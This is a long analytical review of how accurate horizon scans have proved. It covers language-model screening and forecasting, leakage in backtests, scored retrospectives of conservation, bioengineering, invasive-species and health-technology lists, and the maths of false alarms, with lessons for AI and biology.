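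Schmidt and colleagues tested a safer arrangement on 12 past horizon scans and four collections from other reviews. Their software ranks documents by their resemblance to known relevant ones and never rejects any. A language model's yes-or-no answer can also raise a document's rank. Where the records contained enough text to judge, analysts who read the top half of the ranking would have found 92% of the relevant items on average, and those who read the top three-quarters, 99%.

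In theory, this could cut the reading by about 65% while still finding 95% of the relevant items. But nobody running a live scan knows how many relevant items are still unread. With a statistical rule for deciding when it was safe to stop, the reduction fell to about 20%.

The software did worst on a scan of news about quantum technology in healthcare. Without the language model, its ranking was hardly better than a random order. Adding the language model raised recall at the halfway point from 53% to 88%. Most of the remaining errors involved articles about vague and distant possibilities, which are what horizon scans are meant to find. When Schmidt and colleagues removed those articles, recall rose to 96%.

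In these scores, a document counts as "relevant" if an analyst, usually working alone, chose to include it. A search could therefore have perfect recall and still miss every development that later proved important.

### What the documents leave out

Peer review can take many months, and patent offices generally publish applications about 18 months after filing. Preprints and code appear sooner but may not have been checked.

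Some of the most important work is never made public. A company that trains a biological design tool for its own use has little reason to publish a paper about it, and a search would find nothing unless the company advertised for staff, raised money or launched a product. Groups that scan for developments in AI and biology should probably question companies directly, as Sweden's early-awareness group does.

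Searches that rank results by attention overrate hyped ones, because companies and universities promote their results and news sites repeat the claims. Counting the independent groups that have used a method would be a better guide than counting articles about it, though it takes longer.

New ideas are also hard to search for because they often have no settled name. People have called automated laboratories "robot scientists", "self-driving labs" and "autonomous experimentation", and a search for one phrase can miss the others. Embeddings help with this. Zhou and colleagues also used citations, counting a 2024 paper towards a topic if it cited any of the topic's early papers, whatever words it used. However, they had counted earlier years by wording, so some of the growth they measured may come from the change of method. Citations are also harder to use for news articles and code, which seldom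 have reference lists.

Software that looks for similar documents also needs examples to compare them with. Schmidt and colleagues ask users for at least three relevant ones, which may be impossible to provide for a new technology. In *Emerging risks identification on food and feed*, Donohoe, Garnett and colleagues (2018) reported a similar finding by a European Food Safety Authority working group about older tools. Media monitoring and text mining were often not specific or sensitive enough, and worked better when aimed at a known hazard.

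### The trap in testing on the past

One way to test a search system is to give it documents from 2019, for example, and check whether it picks out what became important by 2024. This test may not be valid for a language model because its training data may already include information about 2024, a problem researchers call leakage.

Restricting the documents by date does not fully solve the problem. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, probably because the search engine had learned from the COVID-19 pandemic which pages people would want. Questions can also reveal their answers. If a tester in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100 and already knows the answer, that answer must be no, because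 she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check does not work. They scored five leading models only on questions that were settled after their cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four still did significantly better on the older questions. The information a model legitimately gains from training is most current near its cutoff and becomes outdated for later events, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

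A little leakage can also make a model's forecasts look much more accurate than they should. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would have given a 40% chance to something that then happened. Its squared error, which the Brier score averages across forecasts, would be 0.6², or 0.36. If traces of a news story in the training data move the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.3², or 0.09.

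Zhang and Stadie offer two better checks. One looks for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since without leakage a model's knowledge should fade gradually. The other compares the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the answers were known. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately leaked answers to some models, the checks detected it. In commercial models, they found one clear sign of leakage, but no significant leakage at the cutoff in five models that the usual check would have flagged as suspicious. Tests on past events are therefore still usable if evaluators run these checks.

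Zhou and colleagues asked seven AI systems to name the early signals behind their 25 topics using only evidence up to 2023. The scores were very low, even though the systems were told which topics had become important, which a real scanner would not know. The best system scored 10.1% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and its ten most confident answers covered only 18.5% of the signals on the reference list. Zhou and colleagues could not rule out leakage of later information, but leakage would have raised the scores.

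The result is less damning than it sounds, because two reviewers checked 100 of the answers counted as wrong and judged about half to be plausible early signals. Zhou and colleagues also did not give the task to human experts, who might have done no better. For now, the result is still a good reason not to let a language model choose the signals alone.

### AI forecasters against people

The cleanest way to test forecasting is with questions about events that have not happened yet. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *ForecastBench* this way. Every two weeks it releases 1,000 questions, some from prediction markets and others generated from data on subjects such as conflict and the economy. AI developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts, which are scored as the outcomes become known.

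In the first round, superforecasters clearly beat every AI model, but the gap then closed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

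Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes this in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute compared improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment for the difference becomes less reliable over time. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that forecasters receive the current market price on market questions. After allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters on the site had beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters' median. Parity on those questions may partly mean that both sides stayed close to the price.

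A separate contest with live human opponents had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin was about 20 points. People still took the top four individual places. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the two are now close.

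AI forecasters are therefore roughly level with top human forecasters as a group, at least over short periods. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years away, but it only began in 2024, so it has no results yet for the longer horizons that many scans cover. Organisers could already use these systems for a second estimate of how likely a precisely worded issue is.

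## How past lists of emerging issues turned out

Few organisers of horizon scans have gone back to check their old lists. The fullest attempt comes from conservation. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 15 issues chosen in the first global conservation scan in 2009. They judged that five had since had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones and other portable sensors to collect environmental data. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged.

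The success rate is therefore 73% if moderate effects count and 33% if they don't. People who cite the review tend to favour the higher figure. The scan's organisers told The Applied Ecologist that almost all the issues had grown in importance, citing changes in denitrifying bacteria (microbes that turn nitrogen compounds into gas) as an exception. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* mentions the six issues with moderate effects and the five with larger ones, but not the other four.

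### How the conservation review reached its verdicts

The reviewers briefly summarized the evidence on each issue and counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after 2009. They then used a Delphi-style exercise to score each issue's change in importance.

Article counts don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they measure attention rather than effects. For example, the review placed synthetic meat in the top group almost two years before meat grown from animal cells was first sold, at a restaurant in Singapore in December 2020. Synthetic meat can hardly have had much effect on wildlife by the time of the review. A scan can also create some of the attention that reviewers later count. Other papers have cited the 2009 scan 377 times, which is tiny compared with the literature on microplastics but could matter for an obscure topic.

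The scoring depended on opinion, and the judges were not independent. Eight of the review's nine authors had also co-written the original scan, and the ninth, Nancy Ockendon, helped to organise later ones. They knew the material very well but had a reason to score it generously. To their credit, they reported three failures. A future review could ask outsiders to do the scoring and include some issues the panel had rejected, without telling the scorers which ones.

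There is better evidence that the list was new to its readers. In a 2010 survey of conservation organisations, 77% had not heard of microplastics as an issue, 54% of synthetic meat and 31% of mobile sensing. By 2018 awareness of all 15 issues had risen, but Sutherland and colleagues found that the share of organisations working on an issue had risen for nine and fallen for six.

The review covers only the issues the panel listed, so it cannot measure the scan's sensitivity, meaning the share of important developments that made the list.

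Kemp and colleagues also cite a 2011 review by Parente and Anderson-Parente, which found that a long-term Delphi forecast about health care was accurate on 14 of 18 issues. Both samples are small. With 11 successes out of 15, for example, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 92%.

### What the bioengineering panels checked

When the journal's reviewers asked whether the issues on the 2017 bioengineering list had come into effect, Kemp and colleagues replied that a comprehensive answer would need a separate method and article. Instead, they added a paragraph on four of the 20 issues: human genome editing, military funding, enhanced photosynthesis in crops and vaccine platforms for pandemics. They chose issues that seemed to have become more prominent, so the paragraph includes none that failed to develop.

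A 2024 reprint of the 2020 scan repeats the paragraph and corrects one date. Kemp and colleagues had suggested pairing future scans with systematic reviews of accuracy, but no such review of either list seems to have appeared.

The panels' time bands (within five years, five to ten years, and later) make the lists harder to check. Wintle and colleagues sorted the 2017 issues by "relevance", a measure they called subjective and fuzzy, which they took to mean how soon an issue could measurably interact with risks to society. Kemp and colleagues later reprinted the 2017 list with the same bands but labelled them as the likely timeline for "realisation", even though a technology can become relevant to a regulator years before anyone makes it work.

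### Forty entries compared with events

The verdicts below are an original and informal comparison of both lists with events up to December 2026, not a published result. They come from a single judge who knew how things had turned out. The judge read the text of each entry as well as its title, treated "could" and "may" as "will", and counted the time bands from publication. The rule was as follows:

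- An entry is right if the main change it described has happened.
- It is wrong if its time band ended before the change happened.
- It is too early to judge if the change has not happened and the band is still open.
- It is too vague if it named no outcome that could fail to happen, predicted more of an existing trend without saying how much, depended on a condition that was never met, or bundled together developments that went different ways.

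| Verdict | 2017 list | 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6: gene drives, human genome editing, genetic firewalls, automated design tools, biology as an information science, pandemic platforms | 2: protein design, pig organs for transplant |
| Wrong | 1: enhanced photosynthesis in crops | 0 |
| Too vague | 9: biofuels from captured carbon, defence research, printed body parts and tissue engineering, security of automated labs, the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources, corporate espionage and biocrime, species-based risk lists, ownership models, bioeconomy infrastructure | 7: outsourcing to cloud labs, crops for changing climates, philanthropy, DNA databases, genomics and computing, personalised medicine, governance of cognitive enhancement |
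| Too early | 4: microbiome therapies, vaccines and medicines from plants, illegal drugs from engineered organisms, new makers of medicines | 11: agricultural gene drives, neuronal probes, distributed drug manufacture, engineered phage therapy, farm microbiomes, soil-cleaning plants, edible vaccines, bio-based materials, plants that emit chemical signals, malicious neurochemistry, carbon sequestration |

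In total, eight entries were right, one was wrong, 16 were too vague to judge and 15 could not be judged yet. The next table gives the evidence for the nine definite verdicts.

| Entry | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing (2017) | Within 5 years | He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 |
| Gene drives stay in confined studies (2017) | Within 5 years | Nobody had released one into the wild by late 2022 |
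| Enhanced photosynthesis (2017) | Within 5 years | Field trials succeeded, but farmers had no commercial crop by late 2022 |
| Genetic firewalls (2017) | 5–10 years | In 2023 researchers reported bacteria whose altered genetic code blocked viruses and gene transfer |
| Automated design tools (2017) | 5–10 years | In 2024 researchers reported software that chose protein variants for a robotic lab to make and test |
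| Biology as an information science (2017) | 5–10 years | In December 2022 governments agreed to set up a scheme for sharing the benefits of digital sequence data |
| Pandemic platforms (2017) | After 10 years | Regulators authorised COVID-19 vaccines made this way in 2020 |
| Protein design (2020) | Within 5 years | AI design tools came into wide use from about 2022 |
| Pig organs (2020) | After 10 years | Surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in 2022 |

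Eight right and one wrong isn't a fair success rate, because an entry can be counted right as soon as it comes true but can't be counted wrong until its time band ends. The ten entries with a five-year limit are a fairer sample because all their bands have ended. Three of them were right, one was wrong and six were too vague to judge.

Another judge could easily classify four or five of the 40 entries differently. Pig organs are the most doubtful success, since the entry was about relieving an organ shortage and transplants remain experimental. The entry on digital sequence data was fairly easy to predict, because governments were already discussing the subject when the 2017 list came out.

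### What the lists foresaw about AI

Six of the 2017 entries dealt with AI, automation, DNA synthesis or misuse. They were automated design tools, the ordering of synthetic DNA from online sequences, the security of automated labs, illegal drug production, corporate espionage and biocrime, and military research that others might misuse. Five of the 2020 entries dealt with these topics. They were outsourcing to cloud labs, protein design, genomics and computing, malicious neurochemistry, and the misuse of DNA databases by states.

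The 2020 panel anticipated AI protein design, suggesting that better structure prediction could revolutionize the design of proteins for a chosen function. It correctly placed this within five years. The 2017 list has no comparable entry.

Neither list included genome language models, which learn patterns in DNA much as LLMs learn patterns in text, and can generate new sequences. Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford published a prominent one, Evo, in 2024. The 2020 entry on genomics and computing mentioned using AI to analyse human genomes and possible drugs, but not to write DNA.

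The lists also left out LLMs that help people with laboratory work, although the 2017 panel came surprisingly close. In its entry on automation, the panel predicted that "artificial intelligence-based software will automatically design and analyse experiments", while technicians or robots carried out the lab work, and that such tools would reduce the specialist skills needed. It wrote this years before that shift became a common worry. The panel did not foresee a general-purpose assistant that anyone could question in ordinary language. That is understandable, since even the 2020 panel held its workshop more than seven months before OpenAI described GPT-3, the model that first made such an assistant look plausible to many people.

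It is unclear whether a shortage of AI specialists caused the omissions. The ten-year conservation review found little relationship between participants' expertise and the topics they identified. The 2017 bioengineering list was also weighted towards medicine, even though more of the panel worked on food, farming and the environment. But these findings cover only the issues that panels listed, so they can't show what an absent machine-learning researcher would have suggested.

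The 2017 panel considered the extreme risks posed by small groups with malicious intent and better access to resources, but left them off its list of 20 issues because bioengineers already discussed them widely. Wintle and colleagues stress that the panel did not think such issues less important. This candidate was the closest to what people now call an AI-enabled biological threat, but a reader of the 20 titles would not have known that the panel had considered it.

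AI has since become central to the subject. *Signals and sensemaking* (Haynes Agoro, 2025) names AI in engineering biology as one of the year's three main themes in horizon scanning at the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research and policy body.

### Why vague entries seldom fail

The 2017 entry "Accelerating defense agency research in biological engineering" gave a starting point, the $110 million that the US military research agency DARPA spent on synthetic biology in 2014, but didn't say how much growth would count as acceleration. Kemp and colleagues later reported that military funding had "remained substantial" and named two projects. They presented this as one of the developments since 2017, although funding that stays the same has not accelerated.

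The 2020 entry on genomics and computing made an even safer prediction. It said that additional ethical issues would arise as companies applied more powerful computing to genetic data, and it is hard to imagine that being false. The entry on outsourcing predicted that cloud labs would become "increasingly prevalent" within five years, which would be true if just a handful of new ones opened.

An entry with a clear text can also have a title that is too broad. The 2017 entry "Microbiome-based therapies" was about what synthetic biology would add, such as genetically engineered strains, and no regulator has approved one of those as a microbiome therapy. In 2022 and 2023, US regulators approved two treatments made from gut bacteria, both using bacteria from human donors, so anyone who checked only the title would call the entry a success. The panel could have avoided the ambiguity by adding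 a prediction such as "By November 2027, US or European regulators will have approved a treatment that contains genetically engineered gut bacteria."

The score depends heavily on how vague entries are judged. A lenient judge could count every vague entry as a success because people kept discussing the subject, which would mean that nine of the ten entries with a five-year limit came true. A judge who gave no credit for vague entries would count three. A claim that a scan was "90% accurate" therefore means very little unless the scorer explains what would have counted as a failure.

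Wintle and colleagues could fairly reply that they never set out to make forecasts. They say they wanted to structure a group's judgement about complex futures for which there are no neat data, and that trend analysis would probably be better at predicting precisely defined events. A broad entry can help a ministry decide which subjects to read up on, but it is unreasonable to cite the same entry later as proof of foresight. Adding one or two testable statements to each entry would serve both purposes and take a panel perhaps ten more minutes per issue.

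### Naming a subject, timing it and judging its size

A panel can succeed separately at naming the right subject, predicting roughly when it will matter, and judging how much it will matter. The 2017 entry on pandemics shows how much success can differ among the three. The panel named the subject three years before COVID-19 and correctly predicted that platform technologies would greatly shorten the response. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of the publication of the virus's genome. The panel also correctly warned that political and economic barriers would limit access.

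The panel misjudged the timing, putting the issue more than ten years away. A health ministry that planned by the panel's time bands would have left it until after 2027. The panel also gave standardised influenza vaccines and antibodies grown in plants as examples but left out messenger RNA, the technology behind the first COVID-19 vaccines that Western regulators authorised.

The panel has so far misjudged the size of the shift to plant-based medicines and vaccines. The 2017 entry described a move towards rapid production on an industrial scale, and its main example was the Canadian company Medicago. Canada approved Medicago's plant-based COVID-19 vaccine in February 2022, close to the expected time, but a year later Medicago's owner announced that it was shutting the company down. An investor who had relied on the entry would not consider it a success, although it would count as one if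 scored only on its subject.

The protein design entry was the most accurate. It was right about the subject and timing but too optimistic about the size of the advance. It described catalysts for any desired organic reaction, and medicines that could selectively destroy, suppress or stimulate any malfunctioning tissue. AI tools have made protein design much faster but have not come close to achieving either. Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, lists poor data, the complexity of biology and models' inability to extrapolate beyond their training data among the significant remaining constraints.

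Of the eight entries that came true, six did so within the expected band and two, pandemic platforms and pig organs, came years early. This suggests that "more than ten years" is a poor reason to stop watching an issue, particularly in a field moving as fast as AI. It doesn't prove that panels are generally too cautious, because it is too soon to see late arrivals in the longer bands. Organisers could ask each panellist for an earliest plausible date as well as a best guess, and check the issue again when the first of those dates arrives.

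## Hits, misses and false alarms

Neither the ten-year conservation review nor the comparison of the two bioengineering lists counted the important developments that the panels had missed. An evaluator can include these misses by assessing a scan the way doctors assess a screening test. The scan either flags a development or doesn't, and the development later matters or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes.

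| | It mattered | It did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| **The scan flagged it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The scan did not flag it** | Miss | Correct omission |

Evaluators calculate four rates from this table:

sensitivity = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

specificity = correct omissions ÷ (correct omissions + false alarms)

positive predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

negative predictive value = correct omissions ÷ (correct omissions + misses)

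Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value each mean little alone. A panel could reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everything, or 100% specificity by flagging nothing. A minister who receives the list will care most about positive predictive value, because it is the chance that an item on the list will turn out to matter.

### The 2004 test of the UK's early warnings

The UK's national scanning centre used to predict which new health technologies would have a large impact. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, compared those predictions with experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later. They knew of no earlier attempt to measure the accuracy of such a system. All worked at the University of Birmingham, which housed the centre, so the evaluation was not external.

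| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity | 73% | 64–80% |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 6–30% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 92–99% |

The interval for sensitivity is very wide because few of the technologies had a large impact. Working backwards from the published figures gives a sample of about 118 technologies, of which seven had a large impact. The centre had flagged five of the seven, along with about 30 others. If it had flagged one fewer of the seven, its sensitivity would have been 57%.

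The 98% is the least impressive result in the table, because important technologies were so rare that a centre that flagged nothing would have scored 94%. It is fairer to compare flagged technologies with unflagged ones. About one in seven of the flagged technologies proved important, against about one in 40 of the rest, so the centre's staff clearly had some ability to tell which technologies mattered.

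### Why most alarms are false

The base rate, the share of all candidates that turn out to matter, follows from the other figures by Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something matters divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after a warning = odds before the warning × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

A positive predictive value of 14% means the odds after a warning were 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or 0.163. A warning multiplied the odds by 0.71 ÷ 0.27, or 2.63. The odds before the warning were therefore 0.163 ÷ 2.63, or 0.062, a probability of about 6%.

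The next table applies the centre's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 candidates, first at that base rate and then at a base rate of 1%.

| | 6% matter | 1% matter |
|---|---|---|
| Developments that matter | 60 | 10 |
| Hits | 43 | 7 |
| Misses | 17 | 3 |
| False alarms | 254 | 267 |
| Correct omissions | 686 | 723 |
| **Positive predictive value** | **14%** | **under 3%** |

The panel is equally skilled in both columns, but a smaller share of its warnings are correct in the second because there are fewer important developments to find and slightly more unimportant ones to flag by mistake.

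Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, uses this effect to explain a dispute about weeds. A prominent ecologist had called it futile to try to predict which imported plants would become invasive, yet weed-screening systems had shown high accuracy in tests. Lonsdale points out that both could be right. A system can classify most plants correctly and still produce more false alarms than correct warnings, because so few imported plants become weeds.

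The 1% column may be too optimistic, since it assumes that people stay equally alert when there is less to find. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a study in which researchers added test cases to the normal work of a breast-screening practice, where about 1% of patients or fewer had cancer. The radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancers were common. A panel might likewise miss a larger share of important issues when they are rare, although scoring written summaries is very different from reading X-rays.

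Whether a predictive value of 14% is good enough depends on the response a warning triggers. Suppose that responses always work and all cost the same. At 14%, responding to every warning is worthwhile if a successful response saves more than about seven times the cost of one response. At under 3%, it has to save nearly 40 times that cost. A short briefing paper would easily meet either threshold, but a ban on a technology might well meet neither.

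*Weed risk assessment*, a review of plant-screening systems, concluded that these systems are usually too inaccurate, given how rare weeds are, even after allowing for the harms and benefits of each decision. This conclusion doesn't apply directly to horizon scanning, because a screening system can keep a useful plant out of a country, whereas a horizon scan normally leads only to more investigation.

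More investigation also improves the odds that a flagged candidate is a real threat. If a second team checked the 297 flagged candidates in the 6% column with the same accuracy as the first, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first team's, about 30 hits and 69 false alarms would remain. The predictive value would double to about 30%. But the second team would also throw out some real hits, raising the number of misses from 17 to about 30.

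### Ten years of Britain's invasive-species list

The British list that put the quagga mussel first is a larger test. Hulme would call the exercise environmental scanning, but its outcomes are much easier to check than those of a typical horizon scan. *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* (Roy, Peyton and colleagues, 2014) describes how 28 experts considered 591 species in 2013. They gave each species three scores from 1 to 5, for how likely it was to arrive in Great Britain within ten years, to establish itself and to harm native wildlife, and multiplied the scores together. They took 245 species to a workshop, where participants could overrule the scores. The experts had hoped to rank every species individually but soon decided that this was impossible, so they put the top 30 into ranked groups and left the rest unranked.

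*Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* (Peyton, Rorke and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 (34%) of the 92 species on the final list had arrived by the end of 2022.

| Position on the list | Species | Arrived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 31–92 | 62 | 15 | 24% |

Twelve of the top 20 species arrived (60%), compared with 19 of the 72 unranked species (26%). Nearly all of that difference comes from the top ten, as species ranked 11 to 20 arrived hardly more often than the unranked ones. The panel could therefore pick out a few very likely arrivals but had little ability to order the others.

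The scores for arrival alone were more informative than the results for positions 11 to 20 suggest. Experts had given 16 of the top 20 species the maximum score for arrival, and 12 of those arrived. The other four had scored 4, and none of them arrived. They included the round goby, a fish, which was the only species in the top ten that did not arrive. Across the whole list, 22 of the 46 species with the maximum score arrived, compared with nine of the other 46. These figures support scoring plausibility separately from impact, which the bioengineering panels chose not to do.

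Many of the warnings came shortly before the species arrived. Recorders had reported ten of the 31 species by the end of 2014, the year the list was published, and 17 by the end of 2015. The list was meant to cover a decade, but for more than half of the species it correctly predicted, the authorities had less than three years to prepare.

"Arrived" also means only that somebody found the species in the wild, and one entry is based on a sighting of a lionfish that nobody caught. By the end of 2022, nine of the 31 species had become established and Britain had eradicated three others.

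### The species the panel missed

Another 112 non-native species that were not on the list arrived in the same period, so the panel had predicted 31 of 143 arrivals, or 22%. That figure is unfair because the panel was looking only for harmful species. In a quick review, Peyton and colleagues judged that 24 of the 112 might do harm and were unsure about another 22. If only the 24 count as misses, the scan's sensitivity was 31 ÷ 55, or 56%. If the uncertain ones count too, it was 31 ÷ 77, or 40%. Both calculations assume that all 31 listed arrivals are harmful, which is probably generous.

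Peyton and colleagues suggest that the 2013 scan may have missed species because there was no information on their effects or on how they could reach Britain, because traders were selling them without the experts' knowledge, or because the panel had no specialist in the relevant group of organisms. They expect better data to help, but accept that scans will never catch everything, because about a quarter of invasive species worldwide had no history of invasion. Hulme puts the figure for all alien species at more than half.

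Some omissions came from the scope of the exercise, because the 2013 panel left out microorganisms. According to one estimate that Peyton and colleagues cite, invasive species cost the British economy about £3.9 billion a year, mostly because of ash dieback, a fungal disease. The panel could not have listed ash dieback anyway, because it had already reached Britain, but the next disease like it would not be counted as a miss either. An evaluation that counts only what the organisers chose to look for can make a narrow scan seem better than a broad one.

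Specificity is impossible to calculate from the published results. The experts considered 499 species that they did not list, and Peyton and colleagues do not report how many of those arrived. The 499 would make a good comparison group. If 10% of them arrived, the 34% for listed species would be an achievement, but if 30% did, the panel's selection would have added almost nothing.

### What predicted an arrival

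Peyton and colleagues tested five possible predictors of arrival on the 92 listed species and found two that had a significant effect. Species that had arrived in Britain before 2013 had an estimated 52% chance of arriving again, while other species had a 23% chance of arriving. Arrival was also more likely for species already present in more of the nearby countries. Habitat type, place in the food chain and the number of possible routes into Britain made no significant difference, though with 92 species the test could have detected only a large effect.

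Nineteen of the 31 successes had been recorded in Britain before. A simple rule, "expect the species that have been here already", would have done nearly as well as the panel's top 20, scoring 52% against the panel's 60%. This comparison slightly overstates the rule's performance, because the rule is applied to a list that experts had already narrowed down from 591 species. Still, organisers should want to know how much their panel adds to a rule that anyone could apply quickly.

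### Choosing what counts as success

A horizon scan's success rate depends heavily on the outcome that evaluators choose, and for one UK scan of medicines it could be either 94% or 10%. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) followed 693 medicines that the UK's scanning centre had reported to NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund. NICE gave priority to 94% of them. By November 2021 it had published guidance on 70, or 10%, and had suspended or terminated its work on about 20%, mostly because a company had dropped its application or chosen not to submit evidence. Much of the remainder was still in progress.

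Spain's programme for scanning non-drug health technologies, such as devices and tests, identified 338 between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of those from its main sources, Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues found that 31% had gone on to a full assessment and that the programme had identified all of them three years ahead, a useful lead time. But the 31% is a positive predictive value, so it doesn't measure how many assessed technologies the programme missed. A full assessment is also an official decision that the scan may have prompted, and it doesn't show that the technology changed anything for patients.

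A weaker check is to compare one agency's list with another's. Singapore's health-technology agency identified 1,703 technologies from 2020 to 2023 and completed in-depth assessments of 20. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025) report in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* that 70% of those 20 were in fields on a Canadian agency's list of top trends. This agreement is reassuring if the Canadian list was accurate, but two agencies that read the same journals will tend to miss the same technologies.

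Evaluation of any kind is still unusual. More than 20 years after the test by Simpson and colleagues, the UK's national centre has a new framework for scanning medical devices that has not yet been formally validated, according to *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies* (Gonzalez-Moral, Mkwashi and colleagues, 2026).

### Do the hits show any benefit?

Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* that results like Britain's do not show that scanning reduces harm. One of them, Robert Britton, also worked on the 2013 list and on the evaluation by Peyton and colleagues.

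They first object that a list affects what people find, because recorders look harder for listed species. Suppose that ten listed and ten unlisted species arrive, and that people notice eight of the listed ones but only four of the others. The list would appear to predict arrivals twice as well as it really did. The British data could easily be biased in this way. Seven of the nine listed land invertebrates arrived but only two of the 18 freshwater ones, and Peyton and colleagues accept that this may be partly because land is easier to search. Unlisted animals can go unnoticed for years. The greater white-toothed shrew reached Britain before 2015, but nobody identified it until 2022, from a photograph of one that a cat had killed.

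One purpose of a list is to draw closer attention to the species on it, as Haubrock and colleagues acknowledge. The extra sightings that result are not evidence that the scan reduced the danger.

A related complaint is that evaluators count arrivals when the aim was to prevent harm. A country could predict every invasion and still suffer all of the damage. Haubrock and colleagues would rather measure prevented establishment, faster eradication, shorter response times or avoided losses.

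They also consider the evidence circular, because experts list species already known to invade other places and then count their continued spread as a success. Peyton and colleagues concede a version of this point, noting that species found close to Britain are better known and therefore more likely to be listed.

The most serious objection is that nobody has compared scanning with not scanning. Ranking species uses money and experts' time that could go to border inspections or eradication teams, and without a comparison we can't tell which does more good. Haubrock and colleagues, who do not claim that scanning is worthless, blame the lack of comparisons largely on a shortage of long-term monitoring.

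Peyton and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They argue that preventing an invasion is much cheaper than managing one, that the 2013 list led to practical measures such as an alert system for the Asian hornet, and that scans bring together experts who seldom meet. They also suspect that the authorities find and deal with listed species faster, although they did not measure this. They recommend repeating the exercise every five years. The direct costs are little more than travel and meals, but an earlier estimate valued the time volunteers gave to a scan of 13 UK overseas territories at almost £1 million.

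Their evidence shows that experts can pick out a handful of species that are very likely to turn up. It doesn't show that the method is "cost-effective", as they conclude, because they measured neither the damage avoided nor what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere. On the other hand, Haubrock and colleagues offer no evidence that scanning fails to reduce harm. Scanning is cheap and has prompted some sensible precautions, so the lack of proof is a reason to run better evaluations before anyone considers stopping.

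### How a successful warning can look wrong

Simpson and colleagues, like the National Academies' advisers, worry that people may prevent what a scan warns about. A main purpose of the UK's health warnings was to help control the spread of new technologies. If a warning led a health service not to buy an overpriced device, the device would have had little impact, and the evaluators would have recorded a false alarm.

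Preventing the predicted events can greatly lower a scan's measured accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates at a 6% base rate, the scan produced 43 hits, 254 false alarms and 17 misses. If officials act on the warnings and prevent 20 of the 43 events, an evaluator will find 23 hits, 274 false alarms and the same 17 misses. The measured sensitivity drops from 71% to about 58%, and the positive predictive value from 14% to 8%. If officials prevented all 43 events, both measures would fall to zero.

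Evaluators need evidence before they credit a warning with preventing the event it predicted. For every failed prediction, they should ask who acted on the warning, when, and whether the action could plausibly have stopped the event. If nobody acted, the warning was wrong. Evaluators can then publish the results twice, once counting the plausibly prevented events as false alarms and once leaving them out.

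Counting arrivals has an advantage that Haubrock and colleagues do not mention. Britain eradicated the Asian longhorn beetle, but the warning about it still counted as a hit because the beetle had arrived. If evaluators had counted only lasting damage, they would have marked the warning as a failure. Measuring outcomes at an earlier stage reduces how much a good response distorts the score, although an effective import ban could still prevent an arrival and make a correct warning look false.

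### What carries over to AI and biology

Nobody knows what share of candidate issues in AI and biology will turn out to matter, but if it is a few per cent, most entries on even a well-made list will be false alarms. Serious AI-enabled harm should be far rarer than that. If one candidate in 1,000 led to such harm, about 99.7% of the alarms from a scan as accurate as the UK's health-scanning system would be false. Evaluators would also have to wait for disasters before they could score the scan. It would be better to test whether a scan predicts capability shifts, which are more common and happen earlier, just as a species arrives before it becomes invasive.

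Attention will bias the results here too. After a panel names a capability, researchers are more likely to benchmark it and journalists to write about it, while an unlisted capability may spread without anyone measuring it. Self-defeating warnings could also distort the results more than in ecology, because an AI company can add a safeguard within weeks of a warning.

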